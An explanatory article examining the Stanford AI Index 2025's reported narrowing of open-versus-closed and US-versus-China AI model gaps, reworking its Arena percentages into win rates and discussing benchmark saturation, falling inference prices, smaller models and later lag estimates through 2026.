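# The Stanford AI Index 2025 on the narrowing gaps between open and closed and between US and Chinese AI models

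## What gaps did the AI Index 2025 report, and what do its percentages mean?

The AI Index is a yearly report on artificial intelligence from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI). A steering committee of academics and industry figures leads it, and each edition collects data on research, investment, legislation, public opinion and the performance of AI systems. The eighth edition came out on 7 April 2025, together with Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2025* (2025), a summary in ten charts.

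The edition's chapter on technical performance compared the best closed-weight AI models with the best open-weight ones, and the best American models with the best Chinese ones. In both comparisons, the leader's advantage was large at the start of 2024 and small a year later. The edition also reported that a fixed level of performance had become about 280 times cheaper to use and that a model 142 times smaller could now achieve it.

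Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3.3, and run or modify the model. The weights of a closed-weight model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5, stay with the developer, and others can use the model only through the developer's service, if at all. An open-weight model is not necessarily open source, as Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) points out, because developers often withhold the code or the training data.

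Stanford HAI took the scores behind these comparisons from public leaderboards, repositories, and the companies' own papers, blog posts and product announcements, rather than running the tests itself. It assumed that the companies' figures were "accurate and factual". The chapter gives mid-February 2025 as the date of its scores, although according to a footnote the benchmark data was collected in early January.

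### The reported gaps

The comparisons use one voting site and four fixed tests. The site is Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The fixed tests, or benchmarks, put the same questions to every model and count the correct answers:

- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, among them law, history and computer science.
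- MMMU has about 11,500 college-level questions that come with charts, maps, tables, chemical structures and other images.
- MATH has 12,500 problems at the level of mathematics competitions.
- HumanEval has 164 short programming tasks. The score is the share of tasks for which a model's first program works.

| Comparison | Measure | Earlier gap | Later gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed over open | Chatbot Arena | 8.04% (January 2024) | 1.70% (February 2025) |
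| Closed over open | MMLU | 15.9 points (end of 2023) | 0.1 points (end of 2024) |
| US over China | Chatbot Arena | 9.26% (January 2024) | 1.70% (February 2025) |
| US over China | MMLU | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) |
| US over China | MMMU | 13.5 points (end of 2023) | 8.1 points (end of 2024) |
| US over China | MATH | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) |
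| US over China | HumanEval | 31.6 points (end of 2023) | 3.7 points (end of 2024) |

The Arena rows and the benchmark rows have different units. A gap of 0.3 points on MMLU means that one model answered, for example, 80.3% of the questions correctly and the other 80.0%. The Arena percentage is one model's rating divided by another's, minus one, so it doesn't measure a share of correct answers. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025) blurs this distinction in the list of takeaways on its website, which describes the fall from 8% to 1.7% as happening "on some benchmarks", although both figures come from the Arena alone.

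Stanford HAI mainly credited Llama 3.1 for the improvement of open-weight models on the fixed tests. Meta released Llama 3.1 in the summer of 2024, and its largest version has 405 billion parameters. Other open-weight models followed, including DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek launched in late December.

The figure of 1.70% occurs twice in the table because both gaps compare the same two models. Stanford HAI drew one chart of closed against open models on the Arena and another of American against Chinese models, and both end on the scores 1,385 and 1,362. Another chart, which separates the scores by company, assigns 1,385 to Google and 1,362 to DeepSeek. Google's model was the best closed-weight model and also the best American one, while DeepSeek's was the best open-weight model and the best Chinese one. The two February findings are therefore not independent evidence. A new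 closed American model with a higher score than Google's would have widened both gaps by the same amount.

### How the Arena turns votes into scores

Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (*Chatbot Arena*, 2023) launched the Chatbot Arena site in the spring of 2023 under the name of LMSYS, a research group that grew out of several universities, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the site. A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows answers from two models side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, declaring a tie or rejecting both as bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a famous name cannot sway the visitor.

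Each vote records which answer a person preferred, for whatever reason, and isn't checked against an answer key. Length and formatting can affect that preference, and *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) estimates their effect and subtracts it, a method called style control. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) found that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people on more than 50 models, with 77% of the conversations in English.

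Chiang and colleagues rank the AI models with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors who have not all met equally often. A simple share of votes won would be a poor ranking because the site tends to pair models of similar strength, whose contests are uncertain, so a strong model often faces other strong models. The method gives each AI model one number for its strength, and the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their numbers. A computer finds the numbers that make the votes people cast most likely. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update on the site's methods.

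The site publishes these strengths on the scale of Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, and Stanford HAI still calls them Elo scores. If one model's score is *d* points above another's, its expected win rate against that model is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Two models with equal Elo scores are each expected to win half the time. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64 times in 100, one with a 200-point lead 76 times in 100, and one with a 400-point lead ten times for every loss. Chiang and colleagues use the same formula with *e* in place of 10, so their scores have to be multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 174, to convert them into Elo points.

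The formula uses only the difference *d*, so the votes determine the gaps between the models' scores but not their overall level, which has to be chosen. Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero for their calculation and note that the statistical model is "invariant to addition". Scores around 1,300 are a convention, like the zero of the Celsius scale.

### What the Arena percentages come to

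In the February 2025 comparison, Google's model leads DeepSeek's by 1,385 − 1,362 = 23 points. Dividing by 400 gives 0.0575, and 10 to the power of −0.0575 is about 0.876, so the expected win rate for Google's model is 1/(1 + 0.876), or 0.533. If visitors compared the two models 100 times, they would prefer Google's about 53 times. Detecting this edge from head-to-head votes alone would take roughly 900 votes, leaving ties aside.

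If the site's operators had added 1,000 to every score, Google's model would stand at 2,385 and DeepSeek's at 2,362. The difference would still be 23 points and the win rate still 53 in 100, but the percentage gap would drop from 1.7% to about 1.0%. If they had subtracted 1,000 instead, the gap would be 6.4%, again without any vote changing. The percentage depends on an arbitrary choice of level and has no meaning of its own, for the same reason that 20 °C is not twice as warm as 10 °C.

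The fall from 9.26% to 1.70% shows that the gap narrowed, but it doesn't accurately show by how much. Scores at the top of the list rose during 2024 as better models arrived, and the same lead in points is a smaller percentage of a higher score. A lead of 103 points was 9.26% in January 2024. In February 2025, a model 103 points below Google's 1,385 would have trailed by only 8.0%, even though each side would have won just as often as before. Stanford HAI also did not always divide by the same model's score. In the Arena's coding category, where DeepSeek-V3 had 1,317 and the leader 1,369, the reported gap of 3.8% is a share of the leader's score, while the January 2024 figures only work out as shares of the trailing model's score.

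Win rates avoid these problems, and they can also be calculated for January 2024. Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, a graphic that draws on the Index's data, gives the American lead as 103 points in January 2024 and 23 points in February 2025. A 103-point lead that equals 9.26% implies scores of about 1,215 for the American model and 1,112 for the Chinese one, which gives the American model an expected win rate of 64 in 100. If the American model was also the best closed-weight model, which seems a safe assumption, a gap of 8.04% puts the best open-weight model at about 1,125. The closed-weight model then led by about 90 points, for an expected win rate of 63 in 100.

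The Arena's records from the time fit these estimates. In December 2023 LMSYS listed OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo at 1,217, the American open-weight model Tulu 2 at 1,105 and the Chinese model Yi-34B-Chat, also open-weight, at 1,102. GPT-4-Turbo led them by 112 and 115 points, which corresponds to winning about 66 of 100 matchups against each.

Both gaps narrowed substantially over thirteen months. The best American model would have beaten the best Chinese one 64 times in 100 at the start and 53 at the end, while the best closed model's wins over the best open one would have fallen from 63 to 53. The American lead was smaller to begin with than the word "outperformed" might suggest, since visitors to the site would have preferred the best Chinese model's answer about 36 times in 100 at the beginning of 2024.

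The narrowing between closed and open-weight models owed much to DeepSeek. In the chart of scores by company, Meta's best model scored 1,269 in February 2025, 116 points behind Google's. The best open-weight model had trailed by less than that thirteen months earlier. The chart covers only selected companies and omits Alibaba, some of whose Qwen models are open-weight, so the second-best open-weight model may have been somewhat closer to Google's. Even so, Llama 3.1 can explain little of the narrowing to 1.70%, whatever its effect on the MMLU scores. The Chinese advance was a little broader, since the Arena's top ten in January 2025 also included a model from a second Chinese company, StepFun.

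Stanford HAI used the same kind of percentage for the whole field. The gap between the first and the tenth model fell from 11.9% to 5.4%. The tenth model in the January 2025 list scored about 1,300, so 5.4% is about 70 points, and the first model would be expected to win 60 of 100 matchups against the tenth. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also used percentages, and put the lead of closed models over open ones at 0.5% in August 2024.

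### What the benchmark gaps come to

Gaps on the fixed tests do have a natural unit, the share of questions that a model answers correctly. These tests have a different weakness, which is most severe in MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, the paper that introduced MMLU in 2020, describes 15,908 questions, 14,079 of them reserved for the test itself. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice questions for medical licensing and graduate admission exams. Testers usually show a model five solved examples and then a question with four options, as *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) illustrates, so random guessing scores 25%.

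RoBERTa, one of the first models that researchers tested on MMLU, scored 27.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in March 2023, and OpenAI's o1-preview reached 92.3% in September 2024, which is above the human baseline of 89.8%. MMLU is now saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Critics have also found errors in MMLU's questions, so a model that answers correctly may still be unable to get some of the remaining points. Near this ceiling, the gap tends to shrink as trailing models improve, because the leading models have few points left to gain.

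The fall in the MMLU gap from 17.5 points to 0.3 still reflects real progress by Chinese models. American models scored in the high eighties at the end of 2023, so a gap of 17.5 points put the best Chinese model at around 70%, and a model has to learn a good deal to get from there to the top of MMLU. Chinese models had reached roughly the level that American models were at a year earlier. MMLU could no longer show whether American models had meanwhile moved ahead on harder material.

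The remaining tenths of a point are also too small to mean much. A tenth of a point on MMLU is about 14 of its 14,079 questions. A model that gets about 90% right could score about half a point higher or lower just by chance, depending on which questions are in the test.

The developers' own reporting adds a larger uncertainty. Stanford HAI warned that the MMLU scores companies publish can differ from academic researchers' results by as much as five percentage points, fifty times the reported gap between closed and open models. Part of the difference comes from method. When Google announced Gemini Ultra, for instance, it reported an MMLU score from a prompting technique that other developers had not used, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Stanford HAI nevertheless took companies' scores as accurate and published gaps to a tenth of a percentage point.

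The gap of 0.1 is also hard to reconcile with o1-preview's MMLU score of 92.3% in the same chapter. If that was the best closed-weight score, an open-weight model must have reached 92.2%, but the chapter's account of MMLU includes none that did. Perhaps the comparison excluded OpenAI's o1 models. GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous flagship, scored 88.0% according to the chapter.

Scores on MATH and HumanEval were also near the maximum, with the best reported at 97.9% and 100%. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so the final American lead of 3.7 points amounts to six tasks.

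MMMU was the exception. The best model, OpenAI's o1, scored 78.2%, below the 82.6% that human experts scored in Stanford HAI's comparison, so there was still room for a leader to pull ahead. The American lead on MMMU shrank by only 40%, from 13.5 points to 8.1, while on the other three tests it shrank by 88% or more. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025 Policy Highlights* (2025), a digest for policymakers, described all four gaps as less than 10 points "across the board". That is correct, but it groups the 8.1-point gap on MMMU with a 0.3-point gap on a test that left no room for a larger lead.

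The pattern suggests that saturation hid part of the American lead on the other tests, but it is not proof. MMMU also differs from those tests because its questions involve images, and Chinese developers may have been further behind in that one skill. Results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that drops trivial questions and offers more answer options, are evidence against a hidden lead. On the leaderboard that Stanford HAI reproduced, DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model from January 2025, came first with 84.0%. OpenAI's o1-mini was second with 80.3%, though the full o1 was not on the list.

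## What do the falling prices and smaller models show?

Stanford HAI measured price and size at a fixed level of performance instead of comparing the leading models. It chose a minimum score on MMLU and tracked the lowest price of using a model that reached it, and the fewest parameters such a model had.

### The 280-fold fall in price

Developers charge for their models by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. In November 2022, a model with GPT-3.5's MMLU score of 64.8% cost $20.00 per million tokens, according to Stanford HAI. By October 2024, Google's Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B matched or beat that score for $0.07 per million tokens, a 286-fold drop. Both prices are averages that weight input tokens (the text a user sends) three times as heavily as output tokens (the text the model writes).

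Stanford HAI worked out the figure with Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, which published its own analysis as *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025). Epoch AI went through the models in order of release and kept each one that reached the chosen score at a lower price than any before it. For GPT-3.5's score on MMLU, that left seven:

| Date | Cheapest model | MMLU score | Price per million tokens |
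|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 64.8% | $20.00 |
| 6 March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68% | $2.00 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, new version | 68% | $0.75 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 71% | $0.50 |
| 10 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79% | $0.13 |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 71% | $0.10 |
| 3 October 2024 | Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B | 75% | $0.07 |

Stanford HAI wrote that the price fell over about 18 months, but the first and last dates are 22 months apart. A 286-fold fall is about 43-fold a year if it took 18 months, and about 22-fold a year if it took 22.

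Much of the fall also came at the start. OpenAI's switch from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo cut the price tenfold in just over three months, and the price then fell about 8-fold a year. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the logarithms of all the prices, which reduces the influence of any single one. For this score, the fitted line shows a fall of about 16-fold a year.

Epoch AI repeated the procedure for six benchmarks and several levels of performance on each. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. It fell most slowly for GPT-3.5 Turbo's level on the programming test HumanEval, from $3.25 to $0.12 in a year and a half. It fell fastest for GPT-4o's level on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months, or about 63-fold. The 900-fold figure is that pace extended to a full year, and it is based on four models. Epoch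 AI was unsure that the fastest declines would persist, since they had all begun after January 2024.

Stanford HAI's GPQA example also has a date error. It put the price of a model scoring above 50% at $15 in May 2024, but in Epoch AI's data $15 was the price of GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023. The May 2024 price was $7.50, for GPT-4o.

### Price, cost and the length of an answer

Prices can fall because computing has become cheaper or because providers accept lower profit margins. Epoch AI thought lower margins might explain part of the decline but found no clear evidence of this.

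Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes of falling prices. Any company with the right hardware can offer an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the price of a given score fell 11.7-fold a year across all models but only 4.7-fold among open-weight ones. The difference suggests that competition, as well as lower running costs, reduced the prices of closed-weight models. On GPQA Diamond the two rates were much closer, at 5.3 and 4.6. After allowing for cheaper hardware, Gundlach and colleagues attributed a roughly threefold yearly fall to better algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data.

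A shortage of tokens can also let providers raise prices even if their costs continue to fall. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply in mid-2026.

A price per token also leaves out how many tokens a task requires. OpenAI's o1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Stanford HAI reported that o1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, six times GPT-4o's $2.50 and $10. The user also pays for the intermediate steps. If o1 wrote ten times as much as GPT-4o to solve a problem, the output would cost 60 times as much.

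GPT-3.5's level of performance had become very cheap, but the best available performance had not. With input and output tokens weighted three to one, o1 cost $26.25 per million tokens, more than GPT-3.5 had cost in November 2022. For that price, users got a model that solved 74.4% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o.

Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its price study because their long answers would have made prices per token misleading. For the other models, it found that the cost of running whole tests had fallen at a similar pace to the price per token. The largest discrepancy among six trends was a fall of 200-fold a year instead of 400-fold.

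Gundlach and colleagues included reasoning models and measured the price of running a whole test, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the token price at the time. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, well below Epoch AI's median of 50. They attribute the difference to counting tokens, covering a later period and including more models. Their estimate is also imprecise. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the 90% confidence interval runs from a slight yearly rise in price to a 32-fold yearly fall.

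Over the same period, the price of running the best available model on these tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues explain that both trends can hold at once. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many, the best score costs ten times as much. In an extreme case, OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 per task in its most expensive setting on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Some of the progress on benchmarks therefore came from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, the scores of the best-value models improved about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the price of running the test constant.

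The 280-fold figure is therefore a good guide to the price of simple, high-volume work that a GPT-3.5-level model could already do, such as sorting messages or summarizing short texts, but not to the price of work that only the newest models can do.

### The 142-fold reduction in size

A Stanford HAI figure shows how the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU has changed over time. In 2022 it was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. It was followed by Meta's LLaMA-65B and Llama 2 34B, and then by Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral. In 2024 Microsoft's Phi-3-mini passed 60% with 3.8 billion parameters, about a 142-fold reduction from PaLM.

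PaLM was the wrong starting point. In March 2022, shortly before Google announced PaLM, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) presented Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that scored 67.6% on MMLU. Stanford HAI knew of Chinchilla, since it lists the model among Google's 2022 models in the same chapter. Measured from Chinchilla, the reduction in parameter count is 18-fold over two years, or a factor of about 4 a year instead of 12. The largest step in Stanford HAI's series, the eightfold drop from PaLM to LLaMA-65B, almost disappears, because Chinchilla was only slightly larger than LLaMA-65B.

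The endpoint was also slightly out of date, but this error understated the reduction. Epoch AI's price data include a version of Llama 3.2 from September 2024 that scored 64% with about 3 billion parameters. That model is a little over 20 times smaller than Chinchilla. Small models did improve quickly, but the headline figure overstates the change by a factor of about seven.

### How a small model reaches a high score

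Chinchilla's result came from dividing the same amount of computation differently. Training takes more computation if the model is larger or if it is trained on more text, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to trade one against the other. Hoffmann and colleagues gave Chinchilla a quarter of the parameters of Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion, and about four times as much text, 1.4 trillion tokens, so that training both took the same computation. Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU, 7.6 points below Chinchilla. The researchers concluded from more than 400 training runs that most large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they had been trained on.

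The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens of training text for every parameter. It gives the best model for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model, which, unlike the training cost, recurs with every answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers of small models often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

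A model with fewer parameters may have been trained on more text than a larger one, and its size alone doesn't show how much it cost to train. This complicates Stanford HAI's reading of the rise of small models as a sign that developers could "achieve more with less data and at lower training cost".

The quality of the training data matters too. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, had results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. In the 2026 edition of the AI Index, Stanford HAI credited this to careful selection of training data. Such comparisons have become harder because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter counts of several of their largest models.

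Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called distillation. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B that it had trained on answers from its much larger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled version scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, against 47% for Alibaba's version of the same size, according to data that Epoch AI gathered for *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025). People who use the small model benefit from this gain, but a distilled model's size understates the resources behind its performance because someone had to build the large model first.

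A small model can also score well because its training data contained the test questions, which researchers call contamination. MMLU is vulnerable to this because its questions came from free websites, where developers also gather training text. A developer can also choose training material that resembles a well-known test without copying any questions. Epoch AI thought this had become more common since 2024. None of this shows that Phi-3-mini's score was inflated, but the score came from Microsoft's own paper on the model.

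Microsoft's Phi 4, the $0.12 model in the GPQA price series, reached GPT-4o's level on science questions but not in general conversation. In Epoch AI's data on small models, Phi 4, which has about 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 49% for the first version of GPT-4o. On the Arena, with style control, it was 85 points behind that version, which means that visitors would be expected to prefer its answers 38% of the time. The gap could be because Microsoft had optimized Phi 4 for tests like GPQA, or simply because scientific reasoning is a small part of what visitors ask about.

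### A fixed threshold and a moving frontier

Passing a fixed threshold is much easier than catching the best models, because the best models keep improving. When Phi-3-mini passed 60% on MMLU in 2024, GPT-4 had been far above that mark for a year. Gemini-1.5-Flash-8B matched GPT-3.5 for $0.07 in the month after o1-preview set the MMLU record.

The open-weight models that came close to the frontier were very large. According to Stanford HAI's 2026 edition, Llama 3.1 405B brought the gap between open and closed models to its minimum in August 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 nearly matched the best American model in February 2025. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, more than either Llama 3.1 405B or PaLM, although it uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Small models became good enough in 2024 for tasks that had once needed a large one, while large open-weight models approached the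 best closed ones. Neither trend shows that a model small enough for a laptop had nearly caught the frontier.

Gundlach and colleagues found a similar division in November 2025. On GPQA Diamond, most of the best-value models at low and middle prices were open-weight, while most of the highest-scoring models were closed-weight.

Epoch AI's study of consumer hardware directly measured how far small models trail the frontier. It covered models that a person could run on a single top gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory. That memory has to hold both a model's weights and its working data. Epoch AI assumed that users compress the weights to about half a byte per parameter, which allows models of up to about 40 billion parameters. At the same compression, DeepSeek-R1's weights would take up about 360 gigabytes, more than the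 combined memory of eleven such cards.

Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the best scores of models that fit on a card and another to the best scores of any model, and measured the average time between the lines:

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a composite of several tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| Chatbot Arena, with style control | 12.4 months |

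The three shorter lags draw on overlapping data, since the composite index includes both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The Arena lag is the longest, which fits Epoch AI's warning that developers are more likely to optimize small open models for particular benchmarks and that the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer than the tests indicate. But the small models were also catching up on the Arena, where their scores rose by about 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models.

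A lag of several months can still mean a noticeable difference in quality. In August 2025, the best model in the data that fit on a gaming graphics card, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with about 31 billion parameters, was 79 points behind OpenAI's GPT-5 on the Arena. With that gap, GPT-5 would be expected to win 61 of 100 matchups against it.

Long answers make the lag worse because the working data grow with the length of the text. Epoch AI allowed for about 8,000 tokens, but some reasoning models average 20,000 per answer. At that length, Epoch AI's estimates put the working data at about 15 gibibytes of the card's memory instead of 6.6. That would reduce the largest model that fits from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion.

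Epoch AI's later estimates, from October 2025 and May 2026, cover open-weight models of any size, including those far too large for a home computer, rather than only those that fit on a gaming card. In the May 2026 estimate, the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months.

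## Did the gaps stay closed after February 2025?

Both gaps widened again over the following year. The 2026 AI Index repeated the two Arena comparisons, this time with style control.

| Comparison | Date | Best trailing model | Lead in points | Leader's expected wins in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed over open | May 2023 | Vicuna-13B | 174 | 73 |
| Closed over open | August 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 51 |
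| US over China | February 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 5 | 51 |
| Closed over open | March 2026 | GLM-5 | 49 | 57 |
| US over China | March 2026 | Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | 39 | 56 |

OpenAI's o1, the leader in February 2025, is closed-weight and DeepSeek-R1 is open-weight, so the 5-point lead applies to the comparison between closed and open models as well as the one between the United States and China, although Stanford HAI reports it only for the latter. Open-weight models were slightly closer to the frontier in February 2025 than in August 2024, which Stanford HAI gives as their low point.

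The 2025 edition gave a larger lead for the same month, 23 points, with a Google model in first place. The main known difference between the two calculations is style control, though they may also have used different days in February. With style control, Google's model lost first place to o1, which suggests that visitors had preferred its answers partly for their length or formatting. Under either calculation, the leading model would be expected to win only slightly more than half of its comparisons, 53 or 51 in 100. But the two leads differ by 18 points, almost half of the American lead in March 2026.

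Stanford HAI wrote that by March 2026 the open-weight gap had "reopened" at 49 points and the US–China gap had "effectively closed" at 39. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the leader in both comparisons, and its expected wins against the best open-weight model and the best Chinese model differ by about one in a hundred. The different wording makes sense only because Stanford HAI compared the open-weight gap with its minimum in 2024 and the US–China gap with the large American lead of 2023. The American lead had grown eightfold since February 2025.

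### Objections to the Arena

Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a high Arena score partly reflects how well a company has adapted to the site. Developers could test several versions of a model there privately and publish only the best one. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Picking the best of many results inflates a score even if all the versions are equally good. With 27 such versions and a standard error of 10 points on each score, the highest score would be about 20 points too high by luck alone.

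Access to the site's data was also unequal. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Companies can train on such data, and the researchers found that doing so improved a model's results on a test built from Arena-style prompts.

The Arena's operators replied that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked and that the public ranking included only models the public could use. They also objected that the training experiment had used an automatically graded test instead of the site's human votes. New votes on a released model gradually correct a lucky score, but they don't remove the advantage of tuning a model to suit the site's visitors.

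Most of the companies with plentiful data were American developers of closed-weight models, so these problems may have exaggerated the leads of US and closed models in March 2026. Meta's 27 versions show that a developer of open-weight models could use the same methods. Stanford HAI notes that Meta disputed accusations that it had optimized Llama 4 for rankings.

### From points to months

The lag in months is how long a trailing group's model takes to match a level of capability after a leading model reaches it. Epoch AI usually measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score estimated from many benchmarks. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level five months earlier, with 153.5.

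A trailing group can reduce its lag in months without narrowing the gap in points, because the lag also depends on how fast the frontier is moving. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A seven-point gap is therefore a lag of 14 months at the slower pace and six months at the faster one.

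The Arena scores allow a similar conversion. The best score rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, the 49-point lead of closed-weight models, which gave them only an expected 57 wins in 100, equaled six or seven months of progress by the leading companies. The 39-point American lead equaled about five months.

### Published estimates of the lag

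Several organizations have estimated lags from tests with correct answers or measurable outcomes. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists its studies by date. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* followed in July. That month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

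| Published | Source | Trailing model or group | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since 2023 | General | 3 months on average |
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models of 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
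| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

For its October 2025 estimate, Epoch AI drew one line through the record ECI scores of all models and another through those of open-weight models, then measured the time between the lines at each score. Open-weight models lagged by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3. The gap varied widely. For example, by Epoch AI's ratings, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed-weight model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

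The May 2026 study calculated the lag differently. For every day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the best model overall was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 ECI points. The change from three months to four is too small, and the methods too different, to show that open-weight models were falling further behind.

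Both studies count a statistical tie as catching up, which shortens the lag they report. When Epoch AI required an open-weight model to have the higher score, its 2026 estimate rose from four months to six. That is close to the seven months the frontier would take to gain 8 ECI points at its recent pace. The four-month figure is best read as the time after which an open-weight model may have caught up.

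Chinese models had an average lag of seven months, compared with three for open-weight models, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. One reason is that the open-weight group also includes Meta's Llama models, and Llama 3.1 briefly closed the open-weight gap in 2024. The two comparisons also define a tie differently, and in the country comparison Epoch AI counted two models as equal only if they were within one ECI point. The longest Chinese lag, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. By December 2025, no Chinese model had surpassed the ECI score of OpenAI's o3, released that April.

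CAISI calculates capability much as the Arena calculates ratings, but it scores models against tasks of varying difficulty rather than against each other. As on the Arena, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. Overall, V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months before V4 Pro.

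### Cyber skills, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI's estimate covers only cyber skills, mainly finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and combines two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older.

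DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than the headline range implies. In the simulated attack, it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never led in cyber skills, so V4 Pro was more than seven months behind the leading models on that test. On the short tasks, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, placed it between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which put it five to eight months behind.

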